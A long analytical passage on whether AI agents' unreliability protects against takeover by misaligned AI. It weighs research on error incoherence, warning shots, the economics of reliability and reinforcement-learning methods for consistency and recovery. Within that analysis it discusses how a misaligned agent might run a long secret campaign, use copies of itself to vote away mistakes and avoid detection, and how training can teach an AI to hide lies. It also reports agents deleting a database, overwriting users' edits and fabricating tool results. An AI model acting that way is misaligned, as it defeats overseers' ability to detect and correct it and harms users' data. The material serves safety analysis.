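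Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on models. They gave a model the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. A model that picks the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 has only bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model whose answers scatter around the right one has only variance and scores 1. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs and answering questions about AI safety. For the bugs, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempted fix passed. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models.

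The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter runs of the same task, split at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not prove that length itself causes the incoherence. A long chain of reasoning can perhaps make more wrong options look plausible, whichever model produces it.

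On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent or slightly more so, though the data were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. They concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, but they still worried about developers training AI towards badly chosen goals.

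A forum critic, RobertM, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this conclusion relies on an unusual meaning of "incoherence". The measure is a share of the error, regardless of the error's size, so a model that almost never fails, but fails at random when it does, scores close to 1. RobertM also thought most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or rising as models grew, and argued that the small models in the imitation experiment lacked skill and had no wrong goal to pursue. In a reply, the paper's side agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent and the effect of length their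 most robust finding.

RobertM is right about the measure, as the 100-step plan shows. An agent that slips on 0.1% of steps, always at random, has the highest possible error-incoherence but still finishes the plan 90% of the time. Protection depends on how often an agent fails, which error-incoherence doesn't measure.

METR's results for GPT-5 also fit poorly with the idea that failures on long tasks are mostly random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model had mixed results on about a third and failed every time on another third. All of the error is bias on tasks it always fails, and half is variance on tasks it completes half the time, so variance makes up only about a sixth of GPT-5's error on these tasks. Its consistent failures came from missing skills rather than randomness or a wrong goal.

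Copies of an agent could check one another's work, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies vote on every step, each copy is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 99.3% of the time, and the 100-step plan succeeds 48% of the time. With five copies, it succeeds 89% of the time. But if every copy makes the same mistake on 1% of steps, no number of copies can raise the plan's chance of success above 37%.

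When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. They consider averaging impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually cannot undo an action and try again. Copies of an agent could still vote before acting, which would catch mistakes that are visible in advance. So the "hot mess" view, if correct, is less reassuring than it sounds, because the random failures that make it hard for one agent to stick to a plan for weeks are also the ones that voting and retrying can remove. A gap in skill that all the copies share would be a more dependable obstacle while it lasted.

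### Failures as warnings

An attack that fails in public may protect people from later attacks by better systems. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this idea after a video-game player who charges in before the team is ready and ruins its plan. In its toy model, 1,000 malevolent AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare before attacking. They need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, which is far too early to win. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years. With only three, there is a decent chance that the first attacker is ready.

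The argument depends on how many different guesses the AIs make. A thousand copies of one model would probably share most of their misjudgements, so they might behave more like one AI. titotal expects many different AIs, counting successive versions separately, and argues that early versions would be the worst at both planning and forecasting. titotal's model assumes no sudden leap in ability, and titotal accepts that one would break the argument. A laughably bad attack might also make people less worried.

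Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, so early misbehaviour should serve as a warning. But he expected warnings to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not developers have solved the problem, because a more capable AI can better predict what people will detect. People might then blame the earlier misbehaviour on a lack of intelligence. Training can also hide the problem, because penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would catch.

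Reliability could remove protection most directly by preventing incidents that would warn people about a misaligned agent. An agent that keeps track of its instructions and checks its work before acting would cause fewer embarrassing incidents, whatever its goals. Carlsmith expected buyers to reject systems that misbehave obviously, and he was more worried about systems that behave well enough for people to want to use them. The absence of incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety when an agent is reliable.

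*Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence, argues that people probably would not make good use of any warnings. It says any clear disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI than the kind that could kill everyone, so developers can blame the user or promise that a smarter model will fix it. It also argues that AI developers cannot trace a failure inside a model the way NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 and then build a better spacecraft. By August 2025, it says, people had mostly dismissed cases of AIs lying or trying to escape in laboratory tests.

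The public reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 suggests this was too pessimistic about attention. The reaction is much weaker evidence about whether people will fix the cause. Carlsmith's comparison with climate change is sobering because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have known of the problem for decades without solving it.

The unreliability that produces such warnings also leads agents to do harm by accident, as Replit's agent did. An agent that controls something dangerous can cause a disaster without any secret plan. Frequent accidents could also make warnings harder to recognise. If agents delete files by mistake every week, an administrator who finds missing logs will probably suspect another mistake. Unreliability would then lower d in the formula for repeated attempts.

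### More reliability than commerce needs, or less?

A firm needs an agent to succeed on nearly every run, but a takeover needs to succeed only once. An agent that gets 99% of refunds right would make ten mistakes in every 1,000, and many firms would not let it work alone. If it were as reliable on each step of a 100-step plan, it would finish the plan 37% of the time. Some industries require far more reliability than such a plan would. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

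A takeover, however, would be a much longer task than issuing a refund, and people would be trying to stop it. If a plan needs 10,000 steps to go right, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. It would need 99.99% per step to reach 37%. A firm can split long work into pieces and have a person check each one, which catches mistakes the model wouldn't recover from by itself. But a misaligned agent couldn't ask its supervisor to check its false records, so it would have to find its own mistakes or rely on other copies of itself and any human allies it had recruited.

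A takeover attempt would therefore need less reliability than commercial work only if it were short, or if the agent could fail repeatedly without anyone stopping it. The long, secret campaign that Karnofsky describes would need more from the model itself than most paid work does, particularly in keeping secrets and noticing when someone becomes suspicious. Agents could then become reliable enough to sell widely while still making too many mistakes to hide such a campaign. How long that period lasted would depend partly on how carefully people examined the agents' failures.

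## What reliability is worth to buyers and developers

Commercial pressure can wear away the protection that unreliability gives only if unreliable agents earn their developers less than reliable ones would. But developers already earn billions of dollars from coding agents that often make mistakes. Buyers put up with mistakes that do little harm or that somebody catches in time, so the revenue developers lose to unreliability depends on how much paid work would involve harmful mistakes that nobody catches in time.

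### The break-even success rate

Suppose a firm gives a task to an agent and lets the result take effect without checking it. The task is worth b to the firm if the agent gets it right, a mistake costs c, and running the agent costs k either way. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the firm's average gain per task is:

gain = p × b − (1 − p) × c − k

The gain is positive when:

p > (c + k) ÷ (b + c)

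If a task is worth $100 and costs $1 to run, and a mistake costs $1,000, an agent has to succeed more than 91% of the time to be worth using. If a mistake costs $10,000, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The running cost hardly affects either figure, because the threshold depends mostly on the cost of a mistake relative to the task's value. The table uses the same task value and running cost, and its mistake costs are assumptions that show how far the threshold moves.

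| Task | Assumed cost of a mistake | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that an automatic test will reject if it is wrong | $10 | 10% |
| Answering a customer's question | $200 | 67% |
| Paying a supplier's invoice | $1,000 | 91% |
| Changing a live database | $10,000 | 99% |
| Choosing a drug dose | $100,000 | 99.9% |

A programmer whose code fails a test loses a few minutes. A customer who gets a wrong answer may ask again or take their business elsewhere. Money sent to the wrong account may be gone before anyone notices, and a refund can't undo an injury to a patient. Software work appears twice in the table because the threshold depends on the task rather than the industry.

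A developer's sales can jump when its agent becomes reliable enough for buyers to profit from using it. For example, a firm might process 10,000 invoices a year and lose $1,000 on each mistake. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would cost the firm $11 per invoice, so the firm gives it none. At 92%, it would gain the firm $11 per invoice, so the firm has reason to give it all 10,000. Sales across a whole market rise more smoothly because firms' costs differ, but a developer that crosses a threshold many firms share before its rivals do could take most of that work.

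Reliability also raises the price a developer can charge. Before paying for the agent, this firm gains $1 per invoice at 91% reliability, $89 at 99% and about $99 at 99.9%, and those gains are the most it would pay. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only about $10. If a mistake cost $10,000, the firm would pay nothing at 99% and up to $90 at 99.9%. So the commercial reason to keep improving reliability comes from tasks where mistakes cost more and more, and a developer that sold only customer service agents would soon have no such reason.

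Usually the firm could also pay a person to do the task. If a worker costs w and succeeds with probability h, the agent is the better choice when:

p > h − (w − k) ÷ (b + c)

If a worker costs $30 and gets 97% of these invoices right, the agent's threshold rises from 91% to 94%. If each mistake costs $10,000 and the worker gets 99.5% right, the threshold is 99.2%. The saving in wages makes up for some extra mistakes by the agent, but for fewer as each mistake becomes more expensive.

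Buyers also have to estimate p. An agent has to pass 299 tests in a row before a firm can be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is above 99%, and about 3,000 in a row for 99.9%. The firm may have to repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model. Murphy (November 2026) reported in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* that seven technology leaders counted model changes and agents' permissions among their challenges for 2027.

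The cost of a mistake is just as hard to estimate, because a few disasters can dominate the average. If one mistake in 100 costs $100,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is $1,000. A firm that has seen 50 harmless mistakes would probably guess a much lower figure and trust an agent too soon. Similarly, Replit's agent had seemed useful to Lemkin until it deleted the database.

### Who pays for a mistake

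The firm counts only the costs it bears. If a mistake costs $1,000 but $800 of that falls on a customer who can't claim it back, the firm's threshold drops from 91% to 67%, so weak liability would let it deploy a less reliable agent at the customer's expense. Strict liability would make buyers demand more reliable agents.

The law has not settled how to divide these costs. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, imagines AI agents drafting a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anyone could understand. He asks who would sign it, and whether the signer should be liable for something they couldn't fully read. Developers could accept part of the cost, which would give them a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Replit's offer of a refund was a small step towards this, but a refund covers only the price of the tool, not the damage.

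### When one weak step spoils the rest

Most jobs consist of several steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled this kind of work and named the model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives their step on average. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin the product one time in twenty, or might always leave it slightly flawed. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the expected value of a product with n steps is:

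value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

Because the qualities of the steps multiply, improving one step is worth more when the others are done well. Suppose a ten-step job is worth $1,000 when everything goes right. If nine steps each keep 99% of the value, an agent that raises the tenth from 90% to 99% adds $82. If one of those nine keeps only 50%, the same improvement adds $42. Kremer concluded that firms with skilled workers on all the other steps would bid the most for a skilled worker on the last one, and well-run firms should likewise pay the most for reliable agents.

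An agent's mistakes add up over a long job just as they would over a long secret plan. If a buyer needs a 91% chance of success on a 100-step job, and the agent can't repair its mistakes, the agent has to get about 99.9% of steps right. Unless they add checks, buyers of long unsupervised work would therefore be paying for about the same reliability that a secret plan of that length needs.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied the model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks, leaving the worker more time to do the remaining tasks better. Suppose a worker performs five tasks at a quality of 0.90 each, so that 59% of the value survives. If a machine takes over one task and the extra time raises the other four to 0.93, the firm breaks even when the machine's quality is 0.79. A firm can therefore gain from a machine that does the task worse than the worker did.

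This weakens the pressure for reliability, but other results in the paper strengthen it. Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, and a firm may have to automate several at once to gain anything, even if the machines improve smoothly. A developer could improve an agent steadily for a year with little increase in sales, then sell far more once the agent does its last weak task well enough.

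A late mistake is worse than an early one because it wastes all the work before it. In the version of Kremer's model with successive stages, the most skilled workers therefore take the last ones. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. By the same logic, firms should give error-prone agents the early stages and people the last ones.

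### Augmentation and automation

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, distinguish three ways of doing a step. It is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person verifies the output, and automated if AI does it and nobody looks at that step's output. In their model, a firm can automate steps only within a chain, where AI performs several steps in a row and a worker verifies the last one. A data scientist might have an AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report. If the AI fails, it tries again, so the expected cost is:

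cost of a chain = time to verify the last step ÷ chance that every step succeeds

In one of their examples, a person would need 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and an AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm decides about each step separately, it gives only the last one to the AI, and the work takes 35.4 units. If the AI does all three in sequence, the work takes 15.6. The AI completes the full sequence only about one time in four, but it still cuts the time by more than half because the worker needs only four units to verify each attempt.

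An unreliable agent can therefore be worth a lot of money. But Demirer and colleagues assume that the worker catches every failure and that a failure only means another attempt. This is nearly true of code with good tests, but much less true of a legal opinion or a market forecast, where a wrong answer may look fine for months.

Reliability remains valuable even when failures cost little. In another example, an AI succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α¹¹. When α is below 50%, the firm uses no AI and spends 14 units. Between 50% and about 92%, it gives the AI only the easy step, and the cost falls to a little over 10. Above that, it has the AI do both steps in a chain, and the cost falls to 4 when the AI is perfect. The last eight percentage points save more than the 42 before them. Demirer and colleagues show that each further improvement is worth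 less than the one before as long as the firm organises the work in the same way, but that the value of improving can jump when the firm reorganises.

The order of the steps also matters. When two steps that suit AI are adjacent, one check covers both, but when steps that don't suit it lie between them, the firm may not use AI at all. Coding probably benefits from having suitable steps together, since an agent can write a change, run the tests and fix what fails before anyone looks. In data on how people use Anthropic's models, Demirer and colleagues found that AI did adjacent steps far more often than expected by chance, and did more of the work where the suitable steps were close together. They had to use a language model to order most occupations' tasks, but the pattern also held in business processes that practitioners had ordered.

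### What developers earn already

Anthropic's sales show how much money there is in augmentation. *Anthropic files to go public*, an article from June 2026, put the company's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion and its expected second-quarter revenue at $10.9 billion, with much of the growth coming from programming tools. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The State of AI, an industry site, attributes the growth to the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and similar agent work inside large firms. It also reports that more than a thousand businesses each spend at least $1 million a year with Anthropic.

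These figures are a problem for the argument, because a developer that earns this much from agents that still make mistakes is not under urgent pressure to fix those mistakes. The figures also don't show how much of the revenue comes from work that nobody checks.

But augmentation can grow only so far, because a worker can check only so much in a day. Once every programmer has an agent and spends the day checking its output, the developer can sell more only by making each check cover more work, and longer chains of steps need higher success rates at each step. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this limit. Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. More capable models and new customers could supply much of the growth it needs. But unsupervised work is the largest market that agents have barely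 entered, and mistakes are one of the main reasons they haven't gone further.

Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow by its standards. He blames a period when the practical quality of its models was weak relative to its rivals', and says that people disliked several of its releases. Practical quality includes more than reliability, so this is only weak evidence that buyers spend less on models that make mistakes, but it does show that they can move their spending within months.

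On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies publish before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as a set of ordinary engineering problems. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are a poor guide to what Anthropic spends money on.

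As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan, the company intends to use AI to improve AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That would make Anthropic a major user of its own agents, and it would want them to run long research projects with little supervision, regardless of what outside customers would pay for. But most failed experiments waste only computing time, so by the break-even formula Anthropic could use research agents long before they were reliable enough for a bank to trust them with payments.

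### What buyers complain about

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of its Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of them, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category covers invented facts, fake citations, and checking that takes so much work that it defeats the purpose of using AI.

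The interviews covered AI in general, not just agents, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. Everyone interviewed already used AI, so the study missed people who had been put off AI altogether by its mistakes. Of those interviewed, 81% thought AI had already taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. Most users evidently find AI useful despite its mistakes, as the economics of augmentation would predict.

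The results for organisations are similar. The analyst firm Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and managing invented answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI. Privacy and security came second with 53%, but a two-point gap in a sample of that size could easily be chance. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, September 2026) reported that more than half of firms said such an incident had affected their business or customers. "Gone rogue" is a loose phrase that could cover an agent sending the wrong email. The finding also counts against the idea that unreliability keeps firms from using agents, because these firms had already deployed them.

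Unlike complaints, the Remote Labor Index gives some indication of what buyers would pay to be rid of a problem, because it consists of real freelance projects with prices. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept.

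Import AI (2026) reported that the best score on the index rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Fable 5's score is more than six times the launch figure but still very low for unsupervised work, which needs a success rate of about 50% to break even if a bad result costs a client as much as a good one is worth. If Fable 5's successes were of average value, it would have earned about $23,000 of the $144,000 that the projects in the index are worth, leaving $121,000 for people. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled in roughly the same months, so its sales did not depend on agents that could finish whole projects alone.

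The index does not show that unreliability keeps agents from earning the rest of the money, because it counts a failed project the same whether the agent was unreliable or lacked the capability, as when it can't animate a video at all. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on these tasks to go along with real usefulness, but warn that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

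### Defects or organisations

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, predicts in *It's time to be right* that the defect rate will limit the market for agents more than their capabilities will. He sorts uses by how often agents make mistakes and how serious the mistakes are. Hardly anyone wants an agent that often makes serious mistakes. Frequent trivial mistakes are fine for summaries and one-off scripts. Rare but serious mistakes restrict an agent to experts, because finding such a mistake in software can take more understanding than writing the software did. Everybody can use an agent only when its mistakes are both rare and minor.

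The break-even formula treats all buyers as equally able to cope with a mistake, and the expert-only case accounts for the differences between them. A senior engineer and a shopkeeper could use the same agent for the same task and face very different costs when it fails. Much of the revenue from coding agents comes from people who can cope with mistakes, but they are the smaller part of the market.

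Brooker offers this as a hypothesis, without data. He counts every defect that a user experiences, whether the agent was careless or the problem was too hard for it. A more capable agent makes fewer defects by that count, so capability and defect rate are not really the rival limits he describes. He is more convincing when he says that developers and benchmark-makers give too much attention to agents' best results. He points out that an agent that succeeds once in ten tries is of little use if the other nine results are wrong in ways that are hard to see.

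*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how agents might buy, sell and bargain on people's behalf, and points out that market forces will shape how developers design them. Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, writes in a comment on the paper that he expects agents to fall well short of their potential for many years because firms and institutions change slowly. A firm has to tell an agent what it wants and make sure the agent tries to do it. It must also know how the agent will behave among other agents, get information to it from colleagues who may prefer to withhold it, and persuade customers, suppliers and regulators to deal with it. Bryan lists these obstacles from easiest to hardest, and considers only the first two technical.

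He draws a comparison with a farmer in 1885, who could easily have foreseen electric light and a car for the trip to market. The bigger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power lines. Many of these had still not arrived thirty years later.

Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that the technical problems have been solved. His case therefore shows that reliability would not be enough for agents to transform the economy, not that reliability matters less today. Unreliability also causes some of the organisational obstacles. A supplier might refuse to deal with an agent, or a manager might insist on signing every order, because agents make mistakes. In Demirer and colleagues' model, firms reorganise their work when AI becomes good enough to justify it, so part of the organisational delay would shrink as agents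 improved.

Coding is a rough test of whether organisations are the main limit on sales. If they were, better models would make little difference for years, but Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in two quarters, and its growth slowed when customers thought its models had fallen behind. A programmer can start using an agent without redesigning the company. Bryan is more likely to be right about hospitals and banks, which can't start using agents without such a redesign.

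Because organisations change slowly, developers may not earn the revenue from reliable agents until years after building them. That could discourage a company with little money from investing in reliability, but Anthropic is already committing money far ahead of its sales. The delay also holds back revenue more than it improves safety. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures for an agent that makes almost no mistakes, but the developer would have trained the model at the start of those ten years, and a misaligned agent running on it would not need the hospital to reorganise.

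## How developers train agents to be consistent, recover from errors and stay on task

Premise 3 is that developers work on making agents reliable and succeed. Their main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts it to act more as it did in its better attempts. Agents trained this way learn to repair mistakes almost as a by-product. They usually need separate rewards to learn to act consistently, state their confidence honestly and stop to ask, and developers find these rewards hard to design.

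### Learning from the final result

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says that the company trained its coding model GPT-5-Codex on real programming tasks, partly so it would keep running tests until they passed. A round of such training has four steps.

1. The developer sets up an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it, and gives the agent tools.
2. The agent makes several separate attempts from the same starting point.
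3. An automatic check, such as a set of tests, scores each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the actions in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

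If three of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure −0.375. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

| Agent's chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts end the same way |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

An agent learns as little from a task it almost always completes as from one it almost always fails, so developers get the most from tasks in between. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training an agent repeatedly on a small set of tasks that it had nearly solved.

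Longer tasks also help with training. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't repair its mistakes fails a 100-step task 63% of the time, so about 97% of its groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. A developer who only wants agents to take on longer jobs will therefore also train them to make fewer mistakes per step. But one score for 100 steps doesn't show which step went wrong, so the training needs a great many attempts.

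### Why agents learn to recover

Suppose an agent makes the same early mistake in all eight attempts at a programming task. In three of them it sees a test fail, finds the mistake and fixes it. Those three attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, so training makes checking and fixing more likely, without anyone having to label the mistake or the repair. Training does little to make the mistake itself less likely, because the mistake appears in the successful attempts too.

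Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained small open models from the Qwen3 family, rewarding only the final result. They then put versions from before and after training in the same situations partway through a task and sampled 16 next actions from each. In programming tasks they scored an action by the share of tests its code passed, and in a simple grid game they could calculate the exact value of every move.

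The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After these inserted errors, the trained model finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. During training, the final programming score rose by 0.331, while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

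An agent trained this way needs enough turns to make its repairs. With the full number of turns, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the programming tasks at least once in eight tries, up from 48.3% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, down from 34.0%.

This kind of training would help a misaligned agent with the steps of a secret plan that it can redo, but would do little for irreversible steps, which it has to get right the first time. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about payments and database changes. They propose varying the number of turns allowed during training. This raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the full number of turns, and didn't lower it when they had all of them. It also prevented most of the decline in single-step performance. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt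 something like it, because shorter runs cost less to serve.

### Consistency as a target

Rewarding agents for results does not specifically reward consistency. Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% on one task adds as much to its average reward as raising it from 90% to 100% on another. But the chance of eight successes in a row rises from 0.4% to 1.7% in the first case and from 43% to 100% in the second. Recent models' results still vary a great deal between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of business workflow tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 18% on all 20.

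Training can raise an agent's rate of repeated success without targeting it. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) reports that training on generated customer conversations raised this rate in every domain tested. But the rate rises whenever the average success rate does, so the result doesn't show that the agent became more consistent for its level of skill.

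Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, rewarded consistency directly. At the software company SAP, they ran an agent several times from the same starting point and had a language model compare the runs turn by turn. A pair of actions scored 0 if they were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 if the relation was unclear. The researchers trained a small network to predict the total disagreement over the remaining turns, giving later turns less weight. They then rewarded the agent for keeping that prediction low, regardless of whether it was right.

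Variation here means the standard deviation of an agent's progress across eight runs, divided by its average progress. It fell in seven of eight combinations of model and test, by half in the best case. In the eighth it rose, partly because the agent had learned to fail one task more regularly. Final progress rose in all eight. Even in the best case, the chance of three full successes in a row rose only from 20.0% to 21.4%, and each test used only eight tasks.

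This reward would give a perfect score to an agent that always fails in the same way. Abichandani and colleagues think their agent avoided this because it was already fairly competent when training began. Adding a reward for progress reduced both consistency and performance, perhaps because the progress often came in the last few turns, which left the earlier turns with almost no signal.

### Practising with broken tools and reworded requests

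Developers can also make the practice environment less dependable. In *Bench2Robust*, an Amazon study, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made customer-service tools fail on about 40% of calls, up to a limit per task. Some failures gave an error message, and others silently returned partial, outdated or wrong data. The researchers decided in advance whether each task required the agent to retry, find a way around a blocked tool, or hand the case to a person because every route was blocked. Without this control, an agent that retried blindly might earn a reward by luck.

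In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. Before training, the model solved 64.3% of the test tasks with working tools and 20.1% with faulty ones. Training raised the score with faulty tools to 26.4%. Giving the untrained model a list of substitute tools, recovery rules and past recovery rates raised it to 36.9%, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the list. Training also helped only a little on other work, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use.

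Other developers train agents on their own failures. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes taking a failed run, adding a diagnosis from a second model and having the agent try several ways to continue. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses failed runs to generate new tasks that target the same weakness. For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers had GPT-5 simulate faulty tools and write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples.

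Silent failures are harder to train against. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a result cut short without an error message gives the agent nothing to react to. Agents sometimes invented results even when they received an error message.

How well agents handle failing tools depends on the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their models coped well when tools failed a fifth of the time. Chen and colleagues found that scores fell in 69 of 70 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, by as much as 46.7 points. Their tools failed twice as often and sometimes returned false data, and all seven of their models were open, so the two results are compatible.

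Training for reworded requests uses the same idea of changing details that shouldn't matter. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes giving every tool a new, neutral name and penalising the model if this changes which tool it chooses. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) discusses an earlier method that trains a model to represent paraphrases of an instruction alike. That method improved accuracy on unseen rewordings by an average of 2.5%. Rewording remains a weak point. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that models handled real technical faults better than rephrased requests, with only modest improvement in the latest models.

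### Confidence and stopping to ask

A developer can train for honest confidence by having the model state a probability c that its answer is right and rewarding it with the Brier score. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is:

expected reward = 1 − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.70 if it claims certainty.

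Training a model to state its confidence accurately can go wrong even though the mathematics is simple. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that in one experiment a small Qwen model's stated confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model had probably misread a scale of 0 to 100 as one of 0 to 10, and the training had reinforced the misreading. The problem disappeared when the researchers reran the experiment, so the training process was itself inconsistent.

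Training an agent to stop and ask requires a different reward. Pass-or-fail scoring gives 0 both for stopping and for a wrong answer, so an agent with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. If a developer instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for stopping and −m for a wrong answer, the agent faces the same break-even rule as a buyer. With m = 9, it should go ahead only when it is more than 90% sure. If m is too high, the agent keeps interrupting customers. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for correctly giving up on impossible tasks because they feared that the agent would learn to quit too soon.

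OpenAI noticed that its coding agents were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's own edits. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), it trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, four successive coding models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76. The last gain is small, and other things also changed between models, so the scores don't show how much this training helped. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next version, plus new instructions in the scaffold to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

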